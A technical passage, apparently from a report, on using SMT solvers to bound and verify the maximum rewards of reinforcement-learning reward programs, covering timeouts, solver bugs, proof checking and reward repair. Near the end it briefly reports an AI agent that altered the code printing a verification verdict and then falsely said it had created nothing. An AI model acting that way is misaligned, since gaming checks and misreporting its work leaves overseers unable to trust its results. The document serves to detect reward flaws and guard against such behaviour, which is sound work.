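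MathSAT did not enter the category for floating-point arithmetic alone. In the category with quantifiers, SMT-COMP's *BVFP (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists a tool that combines MathSAT with a quantifier eliminator. The tool solved 25 of 208 problems, while Bitwuzla solved 194. That result probably reflects the quantifiers more than MathSAT's arithmetic, so the study of ESBMC remains better evidence of how MathSAT performs on programs.

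A specialized solver can look better on competition problems than on real programs. Gilot and colleagues sent 1,600 proof obligations from their GitHub functions to three solvers. cvc5 solved 1,595, Z3 solved 1,528 and Bitwuzla solved only 489. Bitwuzla rejected 1,107 because it doesn't support unbounded integers or algebraic data types, which Scala programs use heavily. On the obligations it accepted, Bitwuzla was faster than cvc5, and cvc5 was faster than Z3. Anyone translating a reward program for Bitwuzla should therefore declare step counters and array indices as bit-vectors.

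### KLEE and its floating-point extensions

KLEE's *Releases* (2024), which covers versions up to 3.1 (February 2024), still mentions no symbolic floating-point arithmetic in mainline KLEE, only individual instructions such as absolute value and fused multiply-add. Different teams independently built the two extensions that Liew and colleagues compared, and Imperial College London's *KLEE Float* still describes the result as an extension to KLEE, with its own benchmarks.

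*KLEE Mixed Point* (2024) looks for a compromise. It runs the program on ordinary floating-point numbers but hands the solver a fixed-point approximation, which leads to cheaper integer formulas. The comparison with the other two versions came out as follows:

| Version | Branches covered | Minutes | Real bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainline KLEE | 688 | 37 | 1 |
| KLEE Mixed Point | 1,420 | 219 | 11 |
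| KLEE Float | 1,564 | 784 | 20 |

The fixed-point approximation covers 91% of the branches that KLEE Float covers and takes 28% of the time, but it finds only about half the bugs. It could quickly find inputs for many paths through a reward program. It could not establish an upper bound on the reward, because a path that appears infeasible in fixed-point arithmetic may be feasible in the real program.

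### Searching for a witness

Search-based solvers avoid the large circuits by evaluating the formula on concrete numbers. XSat turns the formula into a function that measures how far an input is from satisfying it, then minimizes that function, which is zero exactly at the solutions. For x > 0 and x + 10,000 ≤ 10,000, the function could be the amount by which the computed sum exceeds 10,000, plus a penalty if x is not positive. At x = 8, the function is 8. Smaller positive values of x lower it, and in single precision it is zero at x = 0.0004 because the sum rounds to 10,000. The witness is correct for the running code because the processor did the rounding.

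JFS uses a fuzzer in place of a minimizer. It generates a small program that tests the constraints one after another and crashes if they all hold, then runs the fuzzer on that program. Any input that causes a crash is a witness. Fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code, so an input that passes the first three of five tests becomes a starting point for finding one that also passes the fourth.

If XSat's search ends above zero, at 0.3 for example, the formula may have no solution, or the search may have stopped at a local minimum that is not a solution. A fuzzer that finds no crash is also inconclusive. Neither tool can show that a formula is unsatisfiable, so they can raise the lower bound on the maximum reward but cannot reduce the upper bound. They are therefore most useful early in the search, alongside an exact solver.

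Research on this approach continues. *parSAT* (2025) runs the search in parallel, and *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (2026) divides it into stages. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* presents GradSAT, a solver that makes the formula differentiable so that it can follow gradients on fast hardware.

### Fixing the maximum bit by bit

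In floating-point arithmetic, repeatedly asking the solver for a state with a higher reward must eventually stop because there are finitely many values, whereas over the reals it may never stop. But double precision has up to 2⁶⁴ values, so the search could still take too long. *Optimization Modulo the Theories of Signed Bit-Vectors and Floating-Point Numbers* (Trentin and Sebastiani, 2019) uses the order of the bits to shorten the search. Among positive numbers, the one with the larger exponent is always larger, whatever the significands, and each bit outweighs all the bits after it. The solver can therefore determine the bits of the reward one at a time from the left.

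Take the gripper program in a toy format with one sign bit, three exponent bits and four significand bits, whose largest finite number is 15.5. For each bit, the solver first tries the value that would make the reward larger:

| Bit | Tried | Meaning | Possible? | Bits so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 0 | r is not negative | Yes | 0 |
| Exponent 1 | 1 | r ≥ 2 | Yes | 0 1 |
| Exponent 2 | 1 | r ≥ 8 | Yes | 0 11 |
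| Exponent 3 | 1 | r is infinite | No | 0 110 |
| Significand 1 | 1 | r ≥ 12 | Yes | 0 110 1 |
| Significand 2 | 1 | r ≥ 14 | No | 0 110 10 |
| Significand 3 | 1 | r ≥ 13 | No | 0 110 100 |
| Significand 4 | 1 | r ≥ 12.5 | No | 0 110 1000 |

The final bits represent 1.5 × 2³ = 12. If the reward can only be negative, as with a pure distance penalty, the best value is the one closest to zero, so the solver tries 0 first for every bit after the sign.

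The method needs at most n + 2 queries for an n-bit format, or 66 for double precision, and it skips a query whenever the latest witness already has the preferred bit. It treats the infinities as the largest and smallest values and returns NaN only if every solution gives NaN. The reported maximum can therefore be an ordinary number even if the reward program sometimes returns NaN, so checking whether r can be NaN requires a separate query.

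Trentin and Sebastiani built the method into OptiMathSAT and tested it on 1,120 problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. Its best configuration solved 1,019, while ordinary bisection solved up to 1,016 and demanding a better witness each time solved up to 1,003, so the choice of procedure mattered little. Without an objective, OptiMathSAT found a solution for 1,048 of the problems in about a seventh of the total time. The hard part is evidently the floating-point arithmetic, which all three procedures must handle at every query.

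### Reals, bits or both

Solving over the reals and adding a margin for rounding is usually the fastest way to prove a bound. On the gripper's best path, the program rounds three times, and each rounding moves a result by at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. The three errors add up to less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision and about one millionth in single precision. If r > 12 is unsatisfiable over the reals, then for the same d and h the code never returns more than 12.00001 in either format.

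Rounding error can send a branch the wrong way and change the reward by a whole bonus, which a margin on the result does not cover. The formula should therefore allow both sides of a branch when the compared value is within its rounding error of the threshold. With this change, the solver finds 11.95 for the gripper at exactly five centimetres, as Python does. The margin also has to grow with the length of the calculation. Bagnara and colleagues recall the Patriot missile battery that failed in the first Gulf War because a tiny error had accumulated while its software kept running. For a reward that adds up thousands of steps or subtracts two huge numbers from each other, a safe margin may be too wide to be useful. Overflow and NaN also need separate checks.

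Bit-precise solving needs no margin and automatically accounts for overflow, NaN and misplaced thresholds, but it can be slow. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) compares integer and floating-point formulas for the same questions about sums of products in a compact number format. With four products, cvc5 took less than a second on the integer version but had no result on the floating-point version when it stopped after an hour. Bitwuzla proved the floating-point version in 499 seconds. With eight products, Bitwuzla needed more than 19 hours on the floating-point version, while cvc5 averaged 4.78 seconds on the integer version. The integer version was exactly equivalent to the floating-point one, which will rarely be possible for a reward program, but the gap shows how much the encoding can affect solving time.

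A bit-precise proof also holds only for one precision and one order of operations. If a compiler or a GPU adds the same terms in a different order, the last bits of the sum can change, and the proof no longer covers the result.

To find flaws, it makes sense to search over the reals and run the original program on each witness. The run takes microseconds and returns a reward the code can actually give. If a witness lies exactly on a threshold and rounding pushes it to the wrong side, trying a few neighbouring numbers will often fix it. This approach misses states that score well only because of rounding, like the robot with the exhausted energy budget. If a program compares accumulated totals with a limit, it is therefore worth using a bit-precise query for at least that comparison.

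The same division of labour can shorten a proof. The search over the reals gives a candidate maximum M, a run of the program confirms that it can return M, and a single bit-precise query for r > M replaces the sequence of queries in an optimization. That query should be easy for the gripper program, which does not multiply inputs together. For a program with several such products, the query may well time out, and the best available bound is then the one over the reals, with its margin.

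## Solver timeouts and partial answers

A query with several products or a long floating-point calculation may run past any time limit, but the queries that finished earlier still bound the maximum. Suppose a witness for the gripper program scores 11.49, the query r > 13 is unsatisfiable, and the query r > 12.2 returns "unknown". The maximum then lies between 11.49 and 13. Each witness raises the lower bound to its score, each unsatisfiable query lowers the upper bound to its threshold, and an "unknown" result changes neither bound.

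If each query covers only one path or one part of the input range, a single unfinished query can keep the upper bound on the whole program's maximum reward high.

Optimizers keep two numbers, the best reward found so far and a proved bound on the maximum. According to a comment on the Stack Overflow question *can i get a solution using timeout when using optimize minimize*, Z3 updates `lower` after unsatisfiable steps and `upper` after satisfiable ones when it minimizes. The roles are reversed when it maximizes, so `lower` is the best reward found and `upper` is the proved bound. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, reports Z3's result as optimal only if the two numbers are equal. It also checks for a solution when Z3 returns "unknown", because Z3 may have found a good one before it stopped.

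cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains that the SMT-LIB command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` requests the reason for an "unknown" result. More time can help if the solver reached a resource limit, but not if its method is incomplete for the formula. A change to Z3's parallel solver, in a copy of the code hosted by Libre-Chip, makes a similar distinction. A worker that reaches its limit on conflicts (dead ends in the search) gets a higher limit or a smaller piece of the problem, but one that stops for another reason, such as an incomplete theory, abandons its piece.

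### "No violation found"

Suppose the gripper program also takes a smoothness score w and, on the grasped-and-lifted path, multiplies the reward by a complicated polynomial in w with values from 0.5 to 1.5. The author states that the reward never exceeds 13. The solver proves this bound within a second for all five other paths, which have only linear arithmetic, but times out on the grasped-and-lifted path.

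A script that counts violations can print 0 when the solver has timed out on a path that contains one, and someone may then write "no violation found" in the report. Here, the reward is 18 when d = 0, h = 1 and the factor is 1.5. Unfinished paths are more suspect than finished ones, because solvers tend to time out where the arithmetic is most complicated, and programmers probably make more mistakes there too.

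### How often queries time out

Most symbolic execution queries are easy to solve. *Shared-Context Batched Satisfiability* (2026) reports that 47 of 9,200 queries checking properties on program paths timed out, or about 0.5%. Of its 3,400 queries for symbolic abstraction, between 17.5% and about 25% timed out, depending on the method. Symbolic abstraction looks for the tightest simple description of a formula's solutions, such as a range for each variable. Finding a maximum is closer to this task than to checking a path property, so it may time out more often than the path queries did.

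Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and cvc5 on many shuffled versions of 100 randomly chosen KLEE queries, with a 20-minute timeout per query. Z3 solved nearly all of them, in about a second on average. cvc5 solved 96% and took 157 seconds on average.

A solver can be fast on average and still be very slow on a few queries. *Desyan* (2025) used Z3 to analyze smart contracts, with an average of 1,115 queries per contract. The solver added less than 80 milliseconds per query on average, but some contracts timed out. One query took about five seconds, mostly because of a bit-vector division.

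### The order of remedies

The program below scores a robot that carries glasses on a tray. Its inputs are the speed v (0 to 2 metres per second), the tray's tilt a (0 to 1), the distance p to the nearest person (0 to 5 metres) and the number n of glasses (0 to 3). Driving faster tilts the tray more, so a is at least v/4.

```python
def reward(v, a, p, n):
    r = 4*v - v*v          # progress minus energy
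    r = r + n * (1 - a)    # glasses on a level tray
    if p > 1:              # keeps away from people
        r = r + 2
    return r
```

A solver for polynomials would finish this program at once, but the same steps apply to programs where it doesn't:

1. Drop terms that cannot affect the question. Only the last bonus uses p, so one can leave it out and add its maximum of 2 at the end. This loses nothing and makes every later query smaller.
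2. Tighten the ranges, because narrow ranges give tight bounds on products. A range that follows from the other constraints is free. Any other range is an assumption, and the result holds only within it.
3. Fix discrete inputs and run the cases separately. The term n(1 − a) is a product of two inputs, but for n = 3 it is just 3 − 3a.
4. Split the domain of a continuous input, for example at v = 1. This comes after the discrete inputs because the best place to cut is a guess, and each further cut of every piece doubles the number of queries.
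5. Bound an additive reward term by term. This is quick but ignores connections between the terms, so it gives only an upper bound.
6. Replace a hard subexpression by a range, as with a call to a simulator. Upper bounds still hold, but witnesses may be spurious.
7. Change the solver, the seed (the starting value for its random choices) or the encoding. This can help enormously, but it is hard to predict which change will.
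8. Run several solvers in parallel, which takes more processors and leaves the formula as hard as it was.

Certora's *Timeouts*, a guide from a company that verifies smart contracts, recommends almost the opposite order. It starts with the tool's settings, since changing them is the least invasive step, then moves to the specification and the code. This order suits a large contract that someone else wrote. A reward program is often only a page long, and simplifying its formula helps whichever solver runs next. A second solver can run in the background during that work.

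It also helps to know which kind of timeout occurred. Certora's guide distinguishes a single query that is too hard from many manageable queries that together use up the total time. For the second kind, running the checks one at a time may be enough. The guide lists nonlinear arithmetic, many paths and many memory updates as the usual causes of timeouts, but the number of operations only roughly indicates difficulty. Solvers cannot finish some formulas with ten nonlinear operations, but have finished others with 120.

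### Spending the solver on the gap

The tray robot's terms have separate maxima of 8 for 4v, 0 for −v², 3 for the glasses and 2 for the distance, which give an upper bound of 13. The first two terms both depend on v and their sum never exceeds 4, so treating them as one term lowers the bound to 9.

Random search can give a lower bound on the maximum reward before any solver runs. Suppose the best of a few thousand random states has three glasses, v = 1.6, a = 0.41 and p = 3, for a reward of 7.61. The maximum is then between 7.61 and 9.

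Fixing n and splitting v at 1 gives eight cases. If v is at most 1, then 4v − v² is at most 3. If v is at least 1, the tilt is at least 0.25, so each glass adds at most 0.75. Adding up the terms gives these upper bounds:

| Glasses | v from 0 to 1 | v from 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.25 |

Six of the eight cases can't beat 7.61, so only the two with three glasses need a solver. This is interval branch and bound with a solver for the last boxes. To test r > 7.7, one leaves out the distance bonus and asks whether

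4v − v² + 3(1 − a) > 5.7

has a solution in either half. It has none, so the final bracket is 7.61 to 7.7. The true maximum is about 7.64, at v = 1.625.

If the solver finishes the slow half but times out on the fast one, the upper end stays at 8.25. Further splits could still lower it. For example, splitting the fast half at v = 1.5 gives upper bounds of 8 and 7.875 for its two parts.

### Splitting and simplifying smart contracts

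The Certora Prover translates a smart contract and a rule about it into a formula and looks for a violation. According to Certora, if a query times out, the tool splits the program at a branch into two smaller programs, one for each side. It checks both and splits again if necessary, up to a maximum depth. A violation in any of these programs shows that the rule fails, so proving the rule requires all of their formulas to be unsatisfiable.

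By default, the tool stops when a piece at the maximum depth times out, because a complete proof is no longer possible. An option makes it continue, which is useful if the user expects a violation or is computing a bracket. In the case of a bracket, a later piece may contain a higher reward, and each finished piece narrows down where the maximum can be.

In the slides Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, in *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, describe two ways to use parallel processors. The tool can work on one piece at a time with many solvers, seeds and encodings, or on many pieces at once with a few solvers each. They also show what simplification can do for contracts that trade currencies. Two functions convert between prices and a discrete scale, using many multiplications of 256-bit numbers. The researchers replaced both with arbitrary functions that obey two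 stated properties, one of which is that a higher position on the scale means a higher price. This cut the number of nonlinear operations from about 90 to three:

| Rule | Original conversion code | With the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | proved in 2 min 41 s | proved in 1 min 49 s |
| 2 | timeout, 6% proved | proved in 35 min 54 s |
| 3 | proved in 16 min 50 s | proved in 3 min |

The proofs apply to the real contract only if the original functions have the stated properties, which requires a separate check. A reward program that converts a distance into a score with a complicated but increasing formula could use the same replacement.

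A larger experiment had less encouraging results. In *Overapproximation of Non-Linear Integer Arithmetic for Smart Contract Verification*, Hozzová, Bendík and colleagues (2024) replaced non-linear integer arithmetic with two looser versions, one linear and one over the real numbers. They tested this on 492 formulas from customers' contracts, with a five-minute limit per run. At least one solver proved 109 of the original formulas unsatisfiable, and using the looser versions allowed solvers to prove 42 more, an increase of 39%. The other 341 remained unproved.

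The looser versions work best alongside the original formula. The linear version failed to settle 53 of the 109 formulas that solvers had already proved. The real-number version made 24 of them satisfiable, so a witness from a loosened formula must be checked against the original.

Solvers also slow down when they have to work out which memory updates can affect each other. *Practical Verification of Smart Contracts using Memory Splitting* (2024) does this analysis before solving and divides the memory into independent pieces. On 229 verification tasks, this made solving up to 120 times faster and removed 16 timeouts. Replacing a dictionary or array in a reward program with separate variables serves a similar purpose.

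### Changing the solver or the encoding

The best encoding depends on the solver. On the 246 formulas that Hozzová and colleagues gave to all four solvers, switching from integers to real numbers raised the number of proofs from 10 to 40 for MathSAT and from 0 to 34 for Yices2, but lowered it from 47 to 20 for Z3. Testing a new encoding with only one solver could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

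Reordering the assertions in a query can also greatly change the solving time, even though it leaves the query's meaning unchanged. When Evans and colleagues shuffled the assertions, one order sometimes took almost no time while the original took nearly 16 minutes. They also collected hard queries, each of which had timed out in at least one of their two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Z3 solved 99% of the shuffled versions of the hard KLEE queries, and cvc5 solved 12%. cvc5 must have timed out on almost all of these hard KLEE queries originally, so the comparison is unfair to it, but the result shows how much a second solver can help. On hard ESBMC queries, Z3 solved 43% and cvc5 solved 9%.

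Rewriting the code can help even more. *Desyan* suggests replacing division with multiplication where possible. *Symbolon* (2026) transforms whole programs before symbolic execution, and the average solving time per query on its 32 test programs fell from 18.3 seconds to 1.2. Some of its transformations limit loops or fix a variable size at one value, which can leave out executions. These transformations are suitable for finding a high reward, but an upper bound on the reward in the transformed program may not hold for the original.

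A solver's strategy is the sequence of simplification and search steps it applies to a formula. Z3 has more than a hundred such steps, called tactics. *Simulate, Refine and Integrate* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) presents SIRISMT, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the next tactic based on the formula's current form. SIRISMT then removes unnecessary tactics and combines the best sequences into a decision tree that Z3 can run. With a limit of ten seconds per formula, Z3 solved 7,564 formulas with the learned strategies and 5,962 with its default.

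However, 1,348 of the 1,602 additional formulas came from one collection of bit-vector problems related to symbolic execution. The increase was 7.2% on the collection of polynomial problems over the real numbers, so a learned strategy looks more promising for bit-precise queries than for rewards with a few products. Someone with only one reward program also lacks formulas to train on, although a strategy that SIRISMT learned on the bit-vector collection raised KLEE's line coverage of other programs from 51% to 57%.

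### Solvers in parallel

A portfolio runs several solvers, or one solver with several seeds and settings, on the same formula and takes the first answer. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) points out that each additional solver helps less, because the fastest one determines the result. The alternative is to partition the formula into smaller cases, but a bad split can make the problem harder.

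Their version of Z3 chooses its splits during the search, based on which comparisons have recently caused conflicts. They tested it on 239 arithmetic problems from the parallel track of SMT-COMP 2025, with 20 minutes for each. Going from one thread to eight main threads and three helpers raised the number solved from 33 to 50. Going from one cvc5 solver to a portfolio of eight raised it from 11 to 15. On nonlinear real arithmetic, the new Z3 solved three of 44 problems instead of two. The competition selects these problems for their difficulty, so easier queries may benefit more, but using eight processors doesn't remove the need to simplify the formula.

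Wilson (2023) writes in *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving* that partitioning does not solve every problem, but finds that it reliably improves a portfolio when it adds variety. For bit-precise queries, Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) connect Bitwuzla to a system that distributes the underlying SAT solving over many processors, in *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob*.

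### Reporting an unfinished analysis

A report on an incomplete analysis should let readers see which inputs the result covers and what is still open. For the tray robot, if the query for the fast half times out, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Highest reward for one step |
| Ranges | v from 0 to 2, a from v/4 to 1, p from 0 to 5, n from 0 to 3 |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers, with no allowance for rounding |
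| Loop bounds | None needed, as the program has no loops |
| Bracket | 7.61 (original program run at v = 1.6, a = 0.41, p = 3, n = 3) to 8.25 (proved) |
| Unexplored paths | None |
| Unfinished cases | n = 3 with v from 1 to 2: "unknown" for r > 7.7 |
| Solver and time limit | Name, version, seed and settings; ten minutes per query; reason for "unknown": timeout |

If the program has loops, the entry on loop bounds should also state whether the unwinding assertions held. If symbolic execution stopped early, the entry on unexplored paths should give the conditions of each abandoned copy and an upper bound on its reward.

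A reader can use this table to check any bound the program's author might have stated. A bound of 9 holds, a bound of 7 is false, and a bound of 8 is undecided.

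## Checking a reported maximum and deciding what to change

The easiest way to check a reported maximum is replay, which means running the original reward code on the witness and comparing the result with the reported value. Replay matters even when the solver works perfectly, because the solver may not have optimized the original code. According to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, Z3 doesn't accept floating-point objectives, so it can only optimize a translation of a floating-point reward.

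It is best to replay each witness twice, once by calling the reward function directly, which tests the translation, and once by putting the simulator into the witness state, which also tests whether the state is possible. The simulator may reject an impossible state or move the gripper to the nearest position it can reach. Each replay must also use the witness values for stored variables such as `prev_d` and for any random draws.

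### Tracing a mismatch

Three numbers help to find the cause of a mismatch: the reported maximum M, the value of the formula at the witness, and the result of the program. To get the formula's value, one can fix all its inputs to the witness's values and query a solver for r.

| Comparison | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| M differs from the formula's value | A solver error, or M is a limit that no state attains |
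| The formula and the program differ, but agree if the program runs on exact fractions | Rounding |
| They differ even on exact fractions | A wrong translation, or an arbitrary value in place of a call |
| They agree, but the simulator rejects or changes the state | A missing input assumption |

The exact run can use Python's `fractions` module, but the constants in the code must also be converted to fractions. Python stores 0.05 as a number slightly above 1/20. If a witness has d = 1/20, the unconverted test `d < 0.05` is therefore true, and the program adds a grasping bonus that the formula does not include.

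A witness from dReal can fail on replay even when the encoding and the solver are correct, because it may satisfy only the formula as loosened by δ. Repeating the query with a smaller δ may produce a witness that passes replay or show that none exists.

A successful replay proves that the program can return M. It provides no evidence that M is the maximum.

### Solver errors

In July 2026, Z3 reported a minimum of 20 for a problem whose true minimum is 55, and the solution it printed had a value of 500. The problem was to find the shortest ruler with ten marks at whole numbers such that all 45 distances between marks differ. *Fix inconsistent optimization result with unvalidated LP bound* (Nachmanson, 2026) explains that Z3 encodes an "all different" constraint on more than 32 terms with an auxiliary function. Z3's arithmetic optimizer doesn't fully take this function into account, so its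 result is only a hint. Z3 stored the hint before checking whether any solution reached it, and kept it when the check failed. It then used the hint to add a constraint that no ruler satisfies, so the next query was unsatisfiable and the search ended with 20 as the answer. An integer reward that also appears inside an unknown function, such as a stand-in for a simulator call, might have triggered the same error.

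The correction also made Z3 time out on real-valued objectives whose limit no state attains, like the 10.45 of the gripper with limited reach, because such a limit always fails the new check. The next day, Nachmanson restricted the change to integers in *opt: fix timeout on real-valued optimization* (2026). Any record of a result should therefore include the exact solver version.

A month later, Nachmanson corrected another error in *opt: don't stop the search on a stalled delta-rational objective* (2026). On 490 random problems, many with products or remainders, the old and new versions gave different optima for five, and the old version was wrong on all five. For one problem, it reported a maximum just above 5 when the true maximum is 25. The new version still missed the optimum on two of the five. The versions agreed in all 6,000 comparisons on linear problems, so a program like the gripper's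 is probably at less risk.

Floating-point solvers have had errors too. In *BanditFuzz*, Scott, Mora and Ganesh generated random formulas and changed them step by step, learning which operations most often made solvers disagree. They found 1,600 formulas on which Z3, CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5), MathSAT and COLIBRI gave inconsistent answers. The operations most likely to reveal a disagreement were ordinary ones: the usual rounding rule, the equality test and the test for a negative number. Many of the formulas may trigger the same few bugs, and the solver versions are now old. But solvers still disagreed on about 20 tasks in CHC-COMP (2026), a competition for solvers of a logical format used in program verification.

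A wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to catch by replaying the witness, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has no witness to replay. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including Z3, which gave one for a satisfiable formula about finite sets in every version he tried.

### Queries at and beyond the maximum

A reported maximum M is a true maximum if r = M is satisfiable and r > M is not. Both queries are necessary. For the ruler, the query for a length below 20 is unsatisfiable, as it would be if 20 were the true minimum, so only the query for exactly 20 reveals the error. For the problem whose maximum is 25, the query for a value above the reported one reveals the error. If M is a limit that no state attains, the first query has to be something like r > M − 0.01 instead of r = M.

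Another easy test is to rescale the reward, since tripling it should triple the maximum. This test would have caught an earlier error in Z3. *Fix inconsistent optimization with scaled objectives* describes a case where Z3 correctly found that a variable a had no minimum but reported −162 as the minimum of 3a.

These queries need no optimization commands, so they also run on a second solver, which should share as little code as possible with the one that produced M. For example, Philipp found that Boolector 3.2.4 and its successor, Bitwuzla 0.9.1, made the same error in reading formulas that define several abbreviations at once, and both reported a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Using one to check the other would have confirmed a false bound. Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes the error.

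### Proofs of unsatisfiability

Some solvers can back up an "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof that a much smaller program checks. On the gripper's grasped-and-lifted path, the proof that r > 12 is impossible needs only three numbers:

1. Substituting r = 2 − d + 10h into r > 12 gives 10h − d > 10.
2. Adding d ≥ 0 once gives 10h > 10.
3. Adding h ≤ 1 ten times gives 0 > 0, a contradiction.

The proof lists the multipliers 1, 1 and 10, and the checker does the arithmetic. Further steps combine the contradictions from all the branch outcomes. Each logical step in the formats Philipp describes lists the earlier facts it uses, so the checker never has to search.

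cvc5 is the most practical general-purpose solver for this at present. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) needed independently checkable proofs and kept cvc5 but excluded Z3. cvc5's *Proof format* explains that a separate checker, Ethos, reads the proofs. cvc5 prints any step that it can't yet justify in this format as a "trust step", and Ethos then answers "incomplete" instead of "correct". In the tests of *Lean-SMT* (2025), which replays cvc5's proofs in the proof assistant Lean, Ethos verified 98% of the proofs.

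Checking Z3's results takes more work. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write detailed proofs and build verified checkers for them. The checkers accepted the proofs for all 3,726 queries from a verifier for Rust programs, in about the time the verifier had taken. These checkers cover only the kinds of formula that this verifier produces. A separate proof-checking chain handles bit-vectors and floating-point addition, subtraction and multiplication under the usual rounding rule.

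*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a small solver that gives a proof whenever it reports that a query is unsatisfiable. With ten seconds per query, it solved 86.7% of a set of program-verification queries, compared with 90.5% for cvc5 and 82.7% for Z3 with proofs turned on. Without proofs, Z3 solves nearly all of them, though the queries come from projects that already used Z3. With a minute per query, Z3 with proofs solves 97.7%.

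*The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) measured how long it takes to check proofs that a circuit is the smallest possible. A solver produced proofs for 111 circuits, and an independent checker accepted them all. Checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving, but the largest proof took 440 seconds to check. Four proofs appeared to fail at first because the script cut off their checks, one of them before the script's stated time limit. All four passed when the limit was removed.

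A valid proof can still be about the wrong problem. Philipp found that Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw earlier constraints. When the user had withdrawn a contradiction, Sundance still answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a correct proof about the constraints as it had read them. The checker should therefore read the original formula itself. Checkers also have bugs, and lrat-check accepted a "proof" with no reasoning in it. No proof covers the translation from the reward code to the formula. For most reward programs, a second solver and careful tests of that translation are probably more useful than a proof.

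### Judging the witness

A confirmed witness may be the success the programmer intended, reveal a flaw in the reward, or be a state that cannot occur. The gripper program's witness for 12 is the intended success, unless the arm's limited reach makes that state impossible.

The state with the knocked cube, which scores 9.95, is harder to judge. It reveals a flaw in the reward if the arm can knock the cube into the air. Someone could look for such a state in training logs or try to produce one in the simulator, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is impossible. Adding a constraint can exclude a state from the solver's results even if that state can occur, so the constraint should be justified by how the robot or simulator works. If the reward is easy to fix, fixing it is safer because the fix still works if the simulator changes.

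### Repairing the gripper program

The lifting term should apply only to a cube that the gripper holds:

```python
    if d < 0.05 and h > 0.2:    # grasped and lifted
        r = r + 10 * h
```

When the cube is in the air without a grasp, r is now −d, which is at most −0.05. The highest score without a grasp falls from 9.95 to 2.95, reached when the gripper is five centimetres from a cube on the table. The overall maximum is still 12, and the rule that no state scores above 5 without a grasp now holds.

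A query over both versions of the program can check whether the repair changes the reward in any state other than those where the cube is in the air without a grasp. The query is unsatisfiable, so there is no such state. The repaired program also passes the comparison that the old one failed. Every state with the cube held above 20 centimetres scores more than 3.95, and no state without a grasp scores more than 2.95.

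The repair increases the jump in reward at the five-centimetre threshold. With the cube one metre up, a rounding error in d there used to change the reward by 2 and now changes it by 12.

The program also still discourages small lifts. A search for high rewards will not find this problem, because it is a low reward for a good state. A suitable query looks for two states with a grasp and the same d, where the state with the higher cube gets the lower reward.

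Giving the resting bonus only when there is no grasp would fix this, but it would also discourage grasping, because a gripper just short of the cube would score 2.95 and covering the last five centimetres would lower the score to at most 2. Deleting the resting bonus avoids both problems. Each repair can create a new flaw, so all the queries have to run again after every change, including those that passed before.

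### Looking for further maxima

To find the next maximum, one adds a constraint that excludes the witnesses already seen and maximizes again. The constraint should exclude a whole kind of behaviour, because over the real numbers the solver can replace a single excluded point with one very close to it. If only the point d = 0 and h = 1 is excluded, the solver can return d = 0.0001 and h = 1, which scores 11.9999. In the original gripper program, excluding every state with a grasp and a lift makes the solver return the knocked cube next.

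Excluding one path at a time can also fail. In the program that clips 12 joint scores, a joint contributes 1 whether its score is above the range or exactly at the upper end, so 2¹² = 4,096 paths share the maximum of 12. Excluding all states where every score is at least 1 doesn't help much, because a state with one score of 0.999 is then among the best. There is no point in continuing once new witnesses are only slightly different from old ones.

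A good place to stop the search is the lowest score of an intended success, which is just above 3.95 in the repaired gripper program. Excluding the intended states leaves a maximum of 5, for the gripper holding the cube on the table. This state deserves attention because it scores higher than some successes. After all states with a grasp are also excluded, the query r > 3.95 is unsatisfiable, which proves that no other kind of state scores as high as a success on a single step. If a witness reveals a flaw, it is usually better to repair the program before looking for more witnesses, since the repair may remove several maxima at once.

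### What a reviewer should ask for

If the analysis is incomplete, the reviewer needs the bracket and the unfinished cases, as in the tray robot's report. For a result that someone presents as final, the reviewer should also ask for:

- A script that runs the unmodified reward code on every witness and prints the reported and actual rewards.
- The answers to r = M and r > M from a second, unrelated solver, with the versions and settings of both. If there is a proof, the checker should have answered "correct" rather than "incomplete".
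- A reason for each input constraint and each cut, and an example from real training runs that satisfies all the constraints.
- A decision on each witness, and a complete rerun after the last change to the program.
- A run on a problem with a known answer, such as Pendulum's documented reward range. Pandey's program had built one type of matrix incorrectly, and only a comparison with a published result revealed it.
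- A planted error that the analysis detects. If someone changes 10h to 11h in the gripper program, the reported maximum should rise from 12 to 13.

The planted error matters because a check that tests nothing also passes. When Philipp planted seven empty tests, including one that compared a file with itself, his system at first accepted all of them. If AI agents did the analysis, the reviewer should rerun it from a clean copy instead of relying on the agents' report. In one of Philipp's experiments, an agent told to defeat the checks changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

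## Results on simulators, payoff programs and graders

No published study appears to have used symbolic execution, bounded model checking or an SMT solver to find the maxima of a collection of reinforcement learning reward functions. Gu (2024) comes near in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. Gu criticizes reinforcement learning platforms for neglecting the correctness of models and reward functions, and uses a model checker to find bugs before training starts. But these bugs concern sensor accuracy and the learning step size in a driving problem, not states that score too high.

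So nobody knows how many reward programs have flaws that a solver could find, or how often the solver would finish. Apart from the execution times and mathematical test functions discussed above, the closest evidence comes from simulators, financial contracts whose payoff is a trader's profit, and graders that score language models.

### Dividing up a simulator's states

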